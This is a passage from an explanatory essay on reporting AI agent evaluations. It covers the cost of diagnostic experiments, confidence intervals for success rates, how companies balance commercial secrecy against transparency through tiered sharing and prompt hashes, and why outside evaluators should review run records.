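A two-part report may not add much work, because the team already has most of the information for the deployment part and software can record much of it automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this for two open-source agents with about 30 lines of code each.

The diagnostic part costs more, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much a mistake would cost. Mansouri and Arai calculated this for a decision about materials, in which the benchmark recorded one property and the decision depended on another. Acting on the benchmark alone gave the wrong decision for 20.3% of the materials. Measuring the second property wherever the benchmark was inconclusive cut the error rate to 0.128%, and was worthwhile if each measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. On the Tox21 chemicals, acting on the benchmark alone was wrong only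 1.19% of the time, so each measurement had to cost less than about 1.2% as much as a wrong decision.

A team that misdiagnoses its agent's failures might spend a month on a memory system when memory isn't the problem. An $800 experiment to find the cause is cheap by comparison. If the team would make the same decision whatever the cause, it can skip the diagnosis and list its suspicions as untested.

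Other readers want a single number, and a report can give them the success rate with its interval, as in "41% (32% to 51%)". ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of the first model to 14 in favour of the second, so a reader who saw only the scores might choose the second for no good reason.

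One number also can't serve every use. Princeton researchers point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. A diagnosis is even harder to reduce to one number. The protocol hint raised the share of runs that found the value by 30 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 20 for another, so the average gain of 5 points describes neither model.

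Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection, because companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Published test questions can end up in training data, and published attack methods can help attackers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI center. The developers keep the questions private so that models can't learn them.

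ISED recommends deciding what to share by audience. The public might get a description of how evaluators built and checked the test, while governments and designated evaluators get more sensitive details under controls. Developers might get the full findings, including vulnerabilities. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several companies already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

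Little of the diagnostic part needs to be secret. A company can publish its hypothesis, the counts in each condition, the exclusions and the dates without revealing its tasks. It can also publish a hash of its prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. Anyone can then check whether two results used the same prompt without seeing its text.

Outsiders can't check a diagnosis from counts alone, because counts don't show whether the two conditions differed in only one way. A company that keeps its run records private should name the outside evaluator who has read them and say whether the evaluator needed the company's approval to publish. If no outsider has read the records, the report should say that readers have only the company's word for the cause.
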